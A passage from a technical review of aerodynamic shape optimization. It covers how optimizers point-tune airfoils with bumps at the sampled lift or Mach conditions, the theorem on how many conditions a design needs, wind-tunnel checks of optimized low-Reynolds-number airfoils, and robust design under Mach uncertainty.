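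| Six-point | 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, each divided by 45 | 90 | Slightly lower over the lower part of the range, with small ripples |

In the two-point run, Drela gave the higher lift coefficient twice the weight because performance in the more important upper part of the range otherwise dropped too much. The resulting airfoil was still worse in practice than the DAE-11, but better than the one-point design. In the six-point run, Drela extended the samples slightly beyond the operating range to leave some margin at the ends.

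The six-point airfoil had the best drag curve of the three and the strangest surface, with six bumps. It also had small random irregularities over most of its length, which the optimizer did not remove because they had almost no effect on the computed drag. Drela concluded that optimized shapes usually need smoothing afterwards.

### How a bump lowers the drag

The bumps act on the separation bubble. The air in the bubble is nearly still, and turbulence has to mix it into the moving air before the flow can reattach. The energy lost in this mixing appears as drag.

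Drela's 1988 paper gives an approximate formula for the direct loss at reattachment:

Δ(ρu²θ) = −ρuδ*Δu

The left side is the increase in the momentum missing from the boundary layer, which contributes to the drag. On the right, ρ is the air density, u is the speed just outside the layer, and Δu is the change in that speed across the reattachment region, negative because the air slows there. The displacement thickness, δ*, is roughly the height of the separated layer above the surface. If nothing else changes, halving δ* halves the increase in missing momentum.

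Lyon, Selig and Broeren (1997) describe two common ways to reduce bubble drag. A designer can shape the pressure distribution so that transition comes earlier, or attach a trip, such as a wire or zigzag tape, to disturb the laminar layer. Trips were impractical on the *Light Eagle* because the crew had to wipe dew or frost off its delicate plastic skin just before flights, so Drela controlled the bubble through the pressure distribution alone.

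The optimizer reduced the height of the separated layer by raising the surface underneath it. In the computed flow, each bump just reaches the separated layer where the layer turns turbulent. The layer can then reattach without mixing away a deep pocket of still air. The forward bumps lie mostly beneath the separated layer, so they hardly disturb the pressure of the flow outside it.

The bump is fixed, so it no longer lines up with the bubble when a change in lift moves the bubble. At a lower lift coefficient, the boundary layer is still laminar when it reaches the bump, where it separates and forms a larger bubble than it would on a smooth airfoil. At a higher lift coefficient, transition moves ahead of the bump much faster than it would on a smooth surface. The boundary layer is then turbulent over more of the airfoil, which increases friction and thickens the layer downstream, and the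 airfoil soon stalls.

The six-point airfoil has the same problem on a smaller scale. Midway between two sampled lift coefficients, the boundary layer turns turbulent over the valley between two bumps. Mixing away the still air in the valley produces the ripples in the drag curve.

Drela had warned about this kind of design in a 1988 paper, though without predicting the bumps. The paper describes an ideal pressure distribution for a single lift coefficient, with no bubble and with transition exactly where the steep pressure rise begins. A small change in angle of attack would ruin its performance, and slight waviness in the surface might too. Drela accepted about 6% more drag on the *Light Eagle*'s main airfoil than an ideal distribution would have given, to make it more tolerant of such variations. If the DAE-11 made a similar compromise, some of the drag that the optimizer removed was drag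 that Drela had accepted on purpose.

### How many conditions a design needs

Drela proposed that a smooth airfoil requires the number of sampled conditions to grow in proportion to the number of design variables. The argument depends on the width of the bumps the optimizer can form, which is about L/K with K sine waves on a surface of length L. If the bubble moves a distance d over the operating range and the engineer samples r evenly spaced conditions, the bubble's positions are about d/r apart.

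When d/r is much larger than L/K, the optimizer has room for a separate bump at each position. The bumps merge into a smooth surface only when the two distances are similar:

d/r ≈ L/K, so r ≈ K(d/L)

Doubling the number of variables therefore doubles the number of conditions. This probably stops being true once the waves are much finer than the bubble, because finer detail then adds little benefit. In the one-point run, the drag had almost levelled off by 40 variables.

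Li, Huyse and Padula (2001) proved the hypothesis in *Robust Airfoil Optimization to Achieve Consistent Drag Reduction Over a Mach Range*, showing that a design with m free variables needs at least m + 1 sampled conditions to avoid being point-tuned. They wrote the proof for Mach numbers, but the algebra also works for lift coefficients.

Let gᵢ be the gradient of the drag at condition i. At the optimum, the weighted gradients cancel:

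w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wᵣgᵣ = 0

Any one gradient is then a combination of the others, so they span at most r − 1 dimensions. If r is no greater than m, at least one direction in the space of shapes is perpendicular to all of them. A small step t in this direction changes the drag at the sampled conditions only by amounts proportional to t². At an unsampled condition, the gradient is generally not perpendicular to the step, so the drag there changes in proportion to t and falls if t has the right sign.

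For a small enough step, the gain at the unsampled condition is much larger than any loss at the sampled ones. The objective does not include the unsampled condition, so it does not favor this step. In Drela's six-point run, the six gradients spanned at most five dimensions. With 90 free variables, this left at least 85 independent directions in which the shape could change with almost no effect on the objective.

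The theorem does not quantify how much performance a design loses from sampling too few conditions. The loss could be large, as in the one-point run, or too small to matter.

Following the rule takes many flow solutions, because each sampled condition needs its own solution at every step and the number of steps grows with the number of variables. If the search takes three steps per variable, a 40-variable design needs 120 flow solutions at one condition but 4,920 at 41 conditions. A design with 80 variables and 81 conditions needs 19,440, about four times as many. Li and colleagues avoided the requirement by adjusting the weights during the search, and they tested this method on transonic airfoils.

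### Using fewer variables

An alternative that takes less computation is to give the optimizer less freedom. An engineer can use fewer variables or limit the curvature of the surface, which has much the same effect. Drela recommended keeping the effective number of variables to an absolute minimum, but he warned that nobody knows the right number, or the right curvature limit, for a new problem. He added that too strict a limit may exclude a much better airfoil.

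A small number of shape variables works well on the DAE-11 problem. Sharpe and Hansman (2025), in *NeuralFoil*, solved a slightly modified version of the six-point problem with 18 variables. They optimized one airfoil with XFOIL and another with NeuralFoil, a neural network trained on XFOIL's results. Both optimizations started from the NACA 0012 and ended close to the DAE-11 in shape and in the drag that XFOIL predicts. The theorem requires 19 conditions for 18 variables, and this problem has only six, so having too few conditions does not always do visible harm.

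For harder problems, Sharpe and Hansman suggest limiting the airfoil's "wiggliness", which they define as the sum of the squared second differences of neighbouring shape coefficients. This sum measures how sharply the surface bends back and forth, and it must not exceed four times the starting airfoil's value. The factor of four is only their rule of thumb, so an engineer must still judge how much curvature to allow.

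Both optimized airfoils also had a slight hollow in the lower surface, about 15% of the way back from the nose, where the DAE-11 is flatter. *Daedalus* had a thin skin of Mylar, a plastic film, stretched over its ribs, and the film would have lifted off the ribs over a hollow. The hollow appeared because the optimizers had no constraint that represented the skin, not because they had too many variables or too few conditions.

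Drela's six-point airfoil was similarly hard to build. It had a strongly curved tail, a hollow in the upper surface near 70% of the chord, and changes of curvature on the lower surface. Fixing these would have meant adding constraints and running the optimization again. Drela concluded that optimization is still trial and error, except that the engineer now revises the optimization problem instead of the shape.

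### What optimization does well

Drela still considered optimization useful because it quickly suggests directions for improvement when a designer has run out of ideas. The six-point run is an example, because the three optimized airfoils were converging on a common shape away from the bumps. With denser sampling, that shape would probably have been slightly better than the DAE-11 at the lower lift coefficients.

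Optimization can also handle unusual structural requirements if an engineer can state them precisely. It suits problems where the aircraft has to perform well at several conditions anyway, or where the constraints leave few free variables. Drela thought inverse design was often better for problems with only one design condition, since an optimizer needs extra conditions just to prevent point-tuning.

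Drela's transonic example had similar bumps at the shock positions. Drela saw no reason to expect three-dimensional wings to be immune.

### The bumps remain untested in air

Drela relied only on MSES calculations when he concluded that the optimizer's solution was correct. The drag and shape converged as the number of variables grew, which shows that the optimizer was close to a minimum of the computed drag. A real airfoil with a bump might still have more drag than MSES computed.

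The problem was badly posed. MSES predicted high drag on either side of the sampled lift coefficient, so the one-point airfoil would have been a poor choice even if the code had been perfect. But the drag reduction at the sampled condition depends on how accurately MSES models a separation bubble over a bump.

Drela reports no wind-tunnel or flight test of the bumped airfoils, and later work on the problem has not supplied one. Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues (2026) included the six-point problem among the 103 benchmark tasks in *ShapeBench*. Like Sharpe and Hansman, they checked airfoils optimized with NeuralFoil against XFOIL. These checks show how closely NeuralFoil matches XFOIL, but XFOIL predicts transition in much the same way as MSES and may share its errors.

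The closest evidence from flight comes from the *Light Eagle*, whose smooth airfoils Drela designed with ISES, a forerunner of MSES. The team coated parts of the wing with kerosene and black powder and towed the aircraft at three lift coefficients. The coating formed different patterns in laminar and turbulent flow. Transition occurred close to the predicted positions, except near the wingtips, where the surface was rougher.

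These flights could not have confirmed a drag reduction as small as the optimizer's. The drag measurements scattered by about 10%, roughly what vertical air movements of 1 centimetre per second would cause. If the wing sections account for 40% of the total drag, reducing their drag by 13 to 16% lowers the total by only 5 or 6%.

The way the code predicts transition gives reason to doubt its accuracy over bumps. A laminar boundary layer turns turbulent when tiny waves in it grow large enough. Codes of this family track the growth with a number n, the natural logarithm of the amplification, and usually place transition where n reaches 9. To save time, the method that Drela cites as the basis of MSES uses a single growth curve, or envelope, that depends on the local state of the boundary layer, instead of following waves of each frequency separately.

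Dini, Selig and Maughmer (1992), in *Simplified Linear Stability Transition Prediction Method for Separated Boundary Layers*, showed that this shortcut is reliable only when the velocity profile keeps the same form along the surface. Otherwise, it places transition too far back in slowing air and too far forward in accelerating air. They also noted that the family of profiles it uses for separated flow does not match measurements inside bubbles. A bump changes the velocity profile over a short distance and acts inside a bubble, so both errors could affect it.

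Würz and Wagner, in *Experimental Investigations of Transition Development in Attached Boundary Layers*, measured the envelope method's error on a glider airfoil in a wind tunnel at Stuttgart. Where the flow in the tunnel began to turn turbulent, a full calculation gave n = 11.3, but the envelope method gave only about 6. They warned that it may be questionable to use the method to compare two slightly different airfoils, which an optimizer does at every step.

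Their measurements can also be used to estimate how far the error could move transition. Inside a bubble on another airfoil, the waves grew about thirtyfold, or by 3.4 units of n, over 3% of the surface length. At that rate, an error of 5 units would move transition by 4 or 5% of the surface length, nearly half the length of that bubble. This is only a rough guide because the *Daedalus* wing flew at a lower Reynolds number. But a bump has to sit under the point of transition, so an error of this size could remove much of the predicted drag reduction or shift it to a different lift coefficient.

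Real transition also depends on vibration, surface roughness and turbulence in the air. In 1988 Drela calculated the drag of the *Light Eagle*'s main airfoil with transition at n = 4, 9 and 14, to represent different levels of disturbance. Lowering n from 9 to 4 reduced the drag at low lift coefficients but increased it at high ones. A bump placed for one level would be in the wrong place at another. The other level would be an unsampled condition rather than missing physics, because the engineer could include several levels in the objective, as Sharpe and Hansman propose.

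Missing physics may therefore have exaggerated the benefit of the bumps, but they would be a bad design even if the code had modeled the physics fully. Testing a rigid model of the one-point airfoil in a low-turbulence wind tunnel, at a lift coefficient of 1.25 and at values above and below it, would show how much of the saving is real.

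## The Stuttgart low-drag airfoil and its wind-tunnel test

Drela's study of the DAE-11 used only calculations. Around 2000, in *Numerical Optimization and Wind-Tunnel Testing of Low Reynolds-Number Airfoils*, Lutz, Würz and Wagner optimized three airfoils for low drag at low Reynolds numbers and tested a modified version of one in a wind tunnel at the University of Stuttgart.

They knew that drag predictions become less certain as the Reynolds number falls, but they gave two reasons for optimizing anyway. An optimizer might produce unconventional shapes that give human designers new ideas. Testing its airfoils in a wind tunnel would reveal weak points in the aerodynamic model, which the engineers could then improve. Using optimization to find a code's errors later became the subject of a dissertation by Cruz (2003), *An Application of Anti-Optimization in the Process of Validating Aerodynamic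 Codes*.

### A search through hundreds of thousands of airfoils

Lutz and colleagues wanted completely new airfoils, so they set no limits on thickness, pitching moment or anything else. They also did not want to rely on a gradient search alone, because it can stop at a local minimum. They remarked that most optimized airfoils published until then looked much like their starting shapes. They used a commercial optimizer, POINTER, which combined a gradient method with a genetic algorithm, which recombines and randomly alters the better designs in a population, and a downhill simplex search, which moves a small group of trial designs by repeatedly replacing the worst.

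This kind of search needs far more analyses than a gradient method. With dozens of design variables, a single run could analyze hundreds of thousands of airfoils. That was practical only because the analysis code needed about a hundredth as much computation as XFOIL.

The code was an extended version of Eppler's. It calculated the frictionless flow, then used the resulting air speeds to calculate the boundary layer. XFOIL also calculates how the boundary layer changes the flow outside it, but the Stuttgart group switched this feedback off. This saved time and made the computed drag vary less erratically from one shape to the next, which helps an optimizer.

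Eppler's method divides the airfoil into sections, and each design variable is the angle of attack at which the air speed outside the boundary layer is constant along one section. The code then calculates the shape that produces those speeds. The optimizer could therefore create a local dip in speed by changing just a few neighbouring variables.

The group used a multipoint design that minimized the average drag at a few fixed angles of attack, and ran the optimization for three Reynolds numbers. The resulting airfoils were 6.34%, 7.43% and 7.77% thick, from the lowest Reynolds number to the highest, and none resembled the NACA section that the first run started from. The middle one, TL 133-O, was optimized for a Reynolds number of 300,000.

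### How the code calculated the cost of a bubble

At these Reynolds numbers the predicted drag depends heavily on how the code treats separation bubbles. Lutz and colleagues wrote a new, deliberately simple model:

1. From separation to transition, the air speed outside the bubble stays constant. The separated layer thickens in a straight line, at an angle taken from an empirical formula.
2. The layer reattaches at the same point where it turns turbulent. There the outside speed drops abruptly to the value from the frictionless calculation.
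3. Across this drop, friction is zero and the displacement thickness does not change.

Under these assumptions, the relation behind Drela's formula for bubble drag has an exact solution. Let θ be the momentum thickness, a length that measures the momentum missing from the boundary layer. Let r be the outside speed at separation divided by the speed at reattachment, and H the displacement thickness divided by θ just before reattachment. Then

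θ(reattachment) / θ(separation) = r² + (H/2)(r² − 1)

If H is 10 and the air is 10% faster at separation than at reattachment, r is 1.1 and θ grows by a factor of 2.26. If the difference is only 2%, the factor is 1.24. If the two speeds are equal, θ does not grow at all, however long the bubble is.

The model uses the air speed only at the two ends of the bubble. Lutz and colleagues pointed out that the speeds in between have no direct effect on the predicted drag.

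### The valley in the velocity distribution

The calculated air speed over the upper surface of TL 133-O dips and recovers shortly before the main slowdown towards the trailing edge. Lutz and colleagues called this dip a valley. The falling speed at the front of the valley makes the laminar boundary layer separate. In the model, the layer becomes turbulent and reattaches at the far end of the valley, just before the main slowdown begins.

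Transition was fixed at what the designers considered the ideal position. The boundary layer stayed laminar as long as possible but was turbulent when it reached the steep pressure rise. On the lower surface, the code predicted laminar flow all the way to the trailing edge.

The formula suggests why this arrangement scored well. At the far end of the valley the speed has risen again, so r is close to 1 and the model adds little drag for the bubble. Without the valley, a bubble would probably have to end partway down the main slowdown, where r is larger. A real bubble also pushes the outer flow away from the surface and changes the speeds that determine r, but the code could not account for this with the feedback switched off.

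A bubble does not necessarily mean that the optimizer exploited an error. Selig (2003), in *Low Reynolds Number Airfoil Design*, compares transition without a bubble, at the end of a short bubble and at the end of a long one. A long bubble causes more drag because the air speed drops further where it ends. For most airfoils, according to Selig, drag is lowest with a thin bubble and only a small drop in speed. The valley was supposed to produce something similar, and the open question is whether real air would separate and reattach where the model predicted.

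Lutz and colleagues gave two possible reasons for the valley, the simplified bubble model and the limited range of lift for which they had optimized the airfoil. Like the bumps on Drela's optimized airfoils, the valley is a local feature that suits particular positions of transition. Li and colleagues' theorem also supports this interpretation, since the optimization used far fewer sampled angles than design variables.

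Another experiment in the Stuttgart paper gives some reason to doubt that the valley would work as calculated. The group made two versions of the NACA 0009, a thin symmetrical airfoil, with progressively sharper noses. Each was meant to provoke a short bubble near the nose at higher angles of attack. The frictionless pressures of the original and the two versions differed clearly, but their measured drag curves were quite similar. Lutz and colleagues concluded that viscous effects can even out large differences in the frictionless pressures. The valley was also a feature of a frictionless calculation, so viscous effects could even it out too, though probably less, because the test of TL 133-O used a higher Reynolds number.

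### The version in the tunnel

The group saved the valley for later experiments. For this test they smoothed it out of the velocity distribution and calculated a new shape, 7.56% thick. The valley was meant to trigger transition, so in its place they put a strip of tape with small raised bumps across the upper surface at 77% of the chord.

They had also calibrated the transition prediction for the tunnel. They designed a symmetrical airfoil on which, at zero angle of attack, the flow turned turbulent without a bubble. Then they moved a tiny pressure probe along its surface to find where friction began to rise. Comparing this position with the calculated growth of disturbances gave a transition threshold of about n = 12, well above the usual 9. The optimizations used the same value, so the airfoils were designed for the tunnel's level of disturbance. The calibration covered only attached flow,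 so it gives weaker support to predictions of transition inside a bubble.

The measured drag of the smoothed airfoil agreed reasonably well with the prediction, and its low-drag range coincided with the design range, so the optimization seemed to have worked.

Lutz and colleagues then compared the airfoil with the RG 15, a hand-designed section popular on model gliders. Because the RG 15 was not designed for these conditions, they expected it to have more drag in the design range.

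| Airfoil | Thickness | Transition on the upper surface | Result at a Reynolds number of 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL 133-O | 7.43% | In a bubble provoked by the valley | Not tested |
| TL 133-O, smoothed | 7.56% | Forced by tape at 77% of the chord | Less drag near the upper end of the low-drag range |
| RG 15 | 8.93% | Natural, with a long, shallow bubble | Lower minimum drag |

Averaged over the design range, the drag of the two tested airfoils was almost identical. Lutz and colleagues called the result "somewhat disappointing".

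### Why the older airfoil did as well

Their first explanation was that the aerodynamic model had weak points. They also thought the smoothing might have done harm, because the code predicted a higher minimum drag for the smoothed shape than for the original.

In its low-drag range, the RG 15 has long, shallow bubbles on both surfaces, and the lower boundary layer stays laminar to the trailing edge. This seemed to work better than a sharply fixed transition followed by a steep pressure rise. The Stuttgart code was poorly suited to assessing such a design, because the design depends on feedback between the boundary layer and the outer flow. The code also estimated total drag from the state of the boundary layer at the trailing edge, using a standard formula that becomes questionable when a bubble extends almost into the wake.

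The agreement between predicted and measured drag suggests that the code had not greatly underestimated the drag of the smoothed airfoil. The optimized airfoil's predicted advantage over the RG 15 may have depended on the valley and disappeared with it. Alternatively, the code may have overestimated the drag of shapes like the RG 15, so the optimizer passed over them. In that case the error e(x) was positive for good airfoils, which can mislead a search as badly as a negative error for poor ones. A predicted drag curve for the RG 15 would help to distinguish between these explanations, but Lutz and colleagues published only its measured drag.

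The test therefore cannot establish that the valley exploited the bubble model, but it does show that confirming an optimized airfoil's predicted drag is not enough to justify the optimization. Without measurements of the RG 15 in the same tunnel, the engineers would have had good reason to call the new airfoil a success.

They suggested repeating the optimization with a code that includes the missing feedback, such as XFOIL, and perhaps with fewer variables. Selig's measurements offer some support for using XFOIL. He coated an airfoil called the E387 with fluorescent oil, which shows where the flow separates and reattaches, and the patterns agreed quite well with XFOIL's predictions at Reynolds numbers of 200,000, 350,000 and 500,000. As with the C-141, though, the comparison covered a conventional airfoil and not the shapes an optimizer might produce. Selig preferred inverse design and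 wrote in 2003 that optimization had had limited success by comparison.

### Two later tests

Optimized airfoils have done better in two recent studies, both at much lower Reynolds numbers. The first concerns *Ingenuity*, the small NASA helicopter that flew on Mars from 2021 to 2024. The Martian atmosphere is so thin that a rotor blade can move at more than half the speed of sound and still have a very low Reynolds number. Before *Ingenuity*'s launch, Koning, Romander and Johnson were already using an evolutionary algorithm to look for better rotor sections (*Optimization of Low Reynolds Number Airfoils for Martian Rotor Applications*).

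*Computational and Experimental Comparison of CLF5605 and roamx-0201 Martian Helicopter Rotor Airfoils* (2025) compares the CLF5605, an airfoil from *Ingenuity*'s rotor, with the roamx-0201, an optimized airfoil from NASA Ames. It uses measurements from the Mars Wind Tunnel at Tohoku University and two simulations, all at a Reynolds number of 20,000 and a Mach number of 0.60, over a range of angles of attack. One simulation resolved even the smallest eddies, while the other computed only the larger ones. The results differed somewhat, but in all three the optimized airfoil had less drag at a given lift, which is better evidence than agreement between two similar codes.

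In the second study, *Aerodynamic Design and Experimental Characterization of an Airfoil at Low Reynolds Numbers*, Jacob, Miranda and colleagues (2026) optimized an airfoil for a Reynolds number of 50,000. They used a gradient-free optimizer and unsteady RANS, which follows slow changes in the flow over time. They then studied the airfoil in a water tunnel and in further simulations. They report that it has about 60% less drag than the DAE-11 at equal lift, and a similar maximum lift.

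Much of that 60% may reflect the choice of baseline. Drela designed the DAE-11 for a full-size aircraft at a much higher Reynolds number, and Jacob and colleagues found that the lift-to-drag ratio depends strongly on the Reynolds number between 10,000 and 100,000. An airfoil designed by hand for 50,000 would be a harder baseline to beat. The team's three-dimensional simulations also consistently underestimated drag at positive angles of attack, so the measurements are a more reliable guide to the size of the improvement.

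## The RAE 2822 airfoil: designs tuned to one Mach number, and robust optimization

The *Daedalus* and Stuttgart airfoils were meant for slow flight, and their optimizers shaped the surface around a separation bubble, a small feature that moves with the flight condition. On a transonic airfoil, the shock wave moves in a similar way. An optimizer can sometimes remove the shock at one Mach number, which reduces wave drag to zero and looks ideal.

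### Why shock-free flow is fragile

From the 1930s to the 1950s, leading scientists disagreed about whether air can pass through a supersonic region over an airfoil and slow down again without a shock, and whether a usable airfoil could do this over a range of speeds. *Morawetz's Contributions to the Mathematical Theory of Transonic Flows, Shock Waves* (Chen, 2023) describes how the mathematician Cathleen Morawetz settled the matter in the 1950s.

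Her theorem concerns frictionless potential flow past a symmetric airfoil, where the flow is smooth, with no shock, and includes a supersonic region next to the surface. If the shape is changed arbitrarily along a stretch of surface that lies inside this region and contains the point of fastest flow, the new airfoil has no smooth flow at the same flight speed. Later work extended the result to asymmetric airfoils and to changes in flight speed with the shape fixed.

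Morawetz showed that the conditions on the rest of the surface already determine the smooth flow, including the flow beside that stretch, so an arbitrary change to the stretch will not fit the flow. Designers can still construct other shock-free airfoils, as Paul Garabedian did by computer, but each one requires a special calculation.

Morawetz (1986), in *Mathematical Problems in Transonic Flow*, shows the computed flow over one of these airfoils. It is smooth at Mach 0.750 and has a distinct shock at Mach 0.752, which is about 0.6 metres per second faster at an airliner's cruising altitude.

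The theorem shows that a shock will appear, but not how strong it will be. Garabedian and Korn's 1971 work, according to Chen, supported the view that small changes to a smooth potential flow cause only weak shocks. By then, engineers had begun to design wings for weak shocks over a useful range of speeds. A shock-free airfoil can therefore still be a good one, but an engineer has to check the drag on either side of the design speed to find out.

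### Drela's redesigns of RAE 2822

Drela did this in the second half of the 1998 study, using the RAE 2822 airfoil. Engineers published wind-tunnel measurements of it in 1979, and it has been a common test case since. *Derivative-free optimization is competitive for aerodynamic design optimization in moderate dimensions* (2025) still uses it as one of three standard shapes.

Drela again used MSES as the analysis code. He held the lift coefficient at 0.733 and the Reynolds number at 2.7 million, and started at Mach 0.74. At that speed the original airfoil's shock is not yet strong enough to separate the boundary layer, but the airfoil is already in its steep drag rise, so an optimizer had plenty of drag to remove.

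| Run | Sampled Mach numbers | Weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-point | 0.74 | 1 | No shock at 0.74; drag falls from 178 to 112 counts there but rises considerably at lower Mach numbers |
| Two-point | 0.68, 0.74 | 1/3, 2/3 | Two bumps on the upper surface; no improvement above 0.74 |
| Four-point | 0.68, 0.71, 0.74, 0.76 | 1/7, 1/7, 2/7, 3/7 | Steep drag rise begins at a higher Mach number; four slight bumps |

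The one-point airfoil, with 40 free variables, had 37% less drag at Mach 0.74. Drela called this saving partly illusory because most of it occurred only near that Mach number.

The reason is the shape of the upper surface, which has a slight bump near the middle of the chord and a flattened region ahead of it. At Mach 0.74, the bump slows the air gradually over the rear of the supersonic region, so no shock forms. At lower Mach numbers, the flattened region makes the air speed up sharply and then pass through a strong shock. Above Mach 0.74, the air speeds up over the bump and again passes through a strong shock, and drag climbs quickly.

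The effect was milder than on the DAE-11 but had the same cause. The two-point airfoil again had one bump for each sampled condition, here at the foot of the shock.

The four-point airfoil was clearly better than the original over most of the range, at least in the calculation. Its upper surface looked smooth, but a plot of the pressure waves in the supersonic region at Mach 0.76 showed waves spreading from three bumps on the surface, located at the shock positions for the three lower Mach numbers. Drela attributed these bumps, like those on the DAE-11, to the limited number of sampled conditions.

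### Structural constraints that left gaps

Drela also had trouble describing the structure of the wing. The first one-point run required a thickness of 12.06% of the chord at only one position, 35% of the way back. The optimizer kept that thickness, thinned the airfoil elsewhere, and reduced the drag by 40%. A jet transport could not use the result because its wing carries bending loads in a spar box, a hollow beam that takes up much of the chord, and the depth of the whole box matters.

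Drela then replaced the thickness constraint with one on strain, the fractional stretching of the skin when the wing bends. For skin at height y, the strain per unit of bending moment and material stiffness is

ε = (y − y₀) / ∮(y − y₀)² t ds

where y₀ is the height of the bending axis, t is the skin thickness, and the integral runs around the airfoil. For flat upper and lower skins a distance h apart, ε is proportional to 1/h, so halving the depth of the box doubles the strain. Drela fixed the root-mean-square strain over the box, which ran from 15% to 65% of the chord. This kept the average depth of the box roughly constant.

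The next airfoil, the one with 112 counts of drag, had a reasonable spar box, but it also had a deep hollow in its lower surface just ahead of the box and a shallower one behind it. The forward hollow helped the lower surface carry lift, but it might have been impractical to build. The strain constraint assumed that nothing outside the box mattered structurally.

The four-point airfoil kept the forward hollow and had a rather thin tail. Its pitching moment was more negative than the original's. Drela had held the moment fixed for the DAE-11 after seeing the optimizer make it more negative, but he did not do so here.

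Zingg, Nemec and Pulliam (2008), in *A comparative evaluation of genetic and gradient-based algorithms applied to aerodynamic optimization*, saw something similar on an airfoil for Mach 0.25. They set minimum thicknesses at six positions, the main one at 35% of the chord. With 18 shape variables, the optimizer hollowed the lower surface on each side of that position. They suggested constraining the cross-sectional area to prevent this. That would probably help, but Drela's experience suggests that it could leave another gap in the constraints.

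Zingg and colleagues also repeated Drela's four-point problem, with the same Mach numbers, weights, lift and Reynolds number. They used a RANS code, started from the NACA 0012, and allowed only eight shape variables. The optimized airfoil had a nearly constant drag coefficient from Mach 0.68 to 0.76. The rule that Li and colleagues proved would call for nine sampled conditions rather than four, but so few variables may be unable to form narrow bumps.

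A gradient method and a genetic algorithm reached almost identical lift and drag at the four conditions. The gradient method needed 480 evaluations to reach roughly the value that the genetic algorithm reached after 101,424. Their agreement makes it likely that the optimum was the best solution to the problem as posed. It is not evidence that the computed drag was accurate, since both methods solved the same flow equations.

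The genetic algorithm also mapped the trade-offs between the four conditions. Shapes that did well at Mach 0.76 did badly at 0.68, and vice versa.

### Averaging over a range of Mach numbers

In 2001, researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center and at ICASE, a research institute based there, proposed treating the Mach number as uncertain. The objective is then the expected drag:

J(x) = ∫ D(x, M) p(M) dM

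Here D(x, M) is the drag of shape x at Mach number M, and p(M) is the probability density of flying at that Mach number. The integral covers the whole operating range, and the angle of attack changes with M to keep the lift at its required value. Huyse (2001), in *Free-form Airfoil Shape Optimization Under Uncertainty Using Maximum Expected Value*, considers the automatic inclusion of each condition's likelihood a key advantage over multipoint design. Someone still has to supply p(M), but basing it on an airline's flight records is better than guessing weights.

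A computer can only run the code at a limited number of Mach numbers, so in practice a weighted sum replaces the integral. That brings back the multipoint formula:

w₁D(x, M₁) + … + wᵣD(x, Mᵣ) = J(x) + s(x)

The last term, s(x), is the sampling error. It becomes more negative when the drag falls at the sampled Mach numbers and rises between them, so, like the code's error e(x), it can mislead the optimizer even if every drag value is correct.

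Huyse and Lewis (2001), in *Aerodynamic shape optimization of two-dimensional airfoils under uncertain conditions*, proposed a simple remedy, which Li and colleagues describe. Before each step, the program shifts the sampled Mach numbers by random amounts. A bump that lowers the drag at one set of Mach numbers is then likely to raise it at the next, so bumps tend not to last, while changes that lower the drag at every set accumulate.

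The remedy makes the estimate of J fluctuate from step to step, so it is harder to tell whether the design is still improving. The program also has to find new angles of attack whenever the Mach numbers change.

### Four objectives, four different winners

Expected drag is one of several objectives that engineers call robust. An invented example with four airfoils, A to D, shows how these objectives differ. Each airfoil flies at five equally likely Mach numbers, and all drags are in counts.

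| Airfoil | Drag at Mach 0.72, 0.73, 0.74, 0.75, 0.76 | Average at 0.73 and 0.75 only | Expected drag | Worst drag | Mean plus a tenth of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 125, 100, 125, 100, 130 | **100** | 116 | 130 | 133.4 |
| B | 104, 104, 106, 110, 126 | 107 | **110** | 126 | 116.9 |
| C | 114, 114, 114, 116, 117 | 115 | 115 | **117** | 115.2 |
| D | 109, 109, 110, 113, 119 | 111 | 112 | 119 | **113.4** |

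A two-point optimizer that samples Mach 0.73 and 0.75 chooses A, which has the highest expected drag of the four designs. The two samples underestimate A's expected drag by 16 counts, compared with 3 for B, 1 for D and zero for C. Moving the sampled points penalizes a design tuned to the earlier ones. If the next step samples 0.72, 0.74 and 0.76, A averages about 127 counts, the highest of the four.

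B has the lowest expected drag and will burn the least fuel if the five speeds are equally likely. If the aircraft instead spends 60% of its time at Mach 0.76 and 10% at each of the other four speeds, D has the lowest expected drag, at 115.5 counts compared with 118 for B.

C is the best design under the worst-case objective. Its average drag is 5 counts higher than B's, but it avoids B's 126 counts at the fastest speed. This objective makes sense if a wing has to meet a drag limit at every speed, but otherwise it lets a rare condition determine the whole design.

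Worst-case optimization doesn't prevent point-tuning either. If it samples only Mach 0.73 and 0.75, it again selects A, whose worst drag at those two speeds is 100 counts. Li and colleagues proved more generally that, under mild assumptions, any airfoil that satisfies the mathematical conditions for an optimum of the weighted sum also satisfies those for a worst-case problem at the same Mach numbers, if each drag is scaled suitably.

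The last column adds a penalty for variation. Padula, Gumbert and Li, in *Aerospace Applications of Optimization under Uncertainty*, describe robust airfoil design as minimizing the mean and variance of the drag. *Surrogate based robust airfoil design* combines the two in a weighted sum and applies it to uncertainty in Mach number, in Mach number and angle of attack together, and in shape. Shape uncertainty matters for transonic airfoils because Morawetz's theorem applies to small manufacturing errors as much as to deliberate changes. Calculating the mean and variance reliably requires many flow solutions, so the study computes them from surrogates, which are fast models fitted to the code's results.

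The engineer also has to choose the weight on the variance. With a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.1, B has the best score, and with a weight of 1, C does. Variance also penalizes unusually low drag. If B had 94 counts at Mach 0.72 instead of 104, it would be better at that speed and no worse at the others, yet its score would worsen from 116.9 to 118.9. For fuel consumption, expected drag seems the most sensible of the four, with a separate limit on the worst drag where the aircraft needs one.

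### The profile optimization method

Li and colleagues kept the sampled Mach numbers fixed and changed the way the optimizer takes a step. They called a plot of an airfoil's drag against Mach number its profile, and their aim was to lower the whole profile at once. Their profile optimization method works as follows:

1. Choose a few Mach numbers and find the angle of attack that gives the required lift at each.
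2. Calculate the drag and lift at each Mach number, with their gradients.
3. Divide each drag by its current value, so that all the Mach numbers start from 1.
4. Using the gradients, look for a small change of shape that makes the largest of these ratios as low as possible while keeping the lift.
5. Adjust the permitted size of the change until the predicted reduction equals a chosen figure, such as 5%.
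6. If several changes would achieve this, take the one that alters the airfoil least.
7. Apply the change and repeat. Stop when no small change lowers the drag at all the Mach numbers, or when a step fails at one of them and the total gain is negligible.

The third step resets the weights every time, so the drag has to fall by the same percentage even at a Mach number where it is already low. The sixth step discourages small irregularities that contribute almost nothing to the predicted drag. Li and Padula explain in *Using High Resolution Design Spaces for Aerodynamic Shape Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2004) that such irregularities also make the gradient-based predictions inaccurate, which can cause the search to fail.

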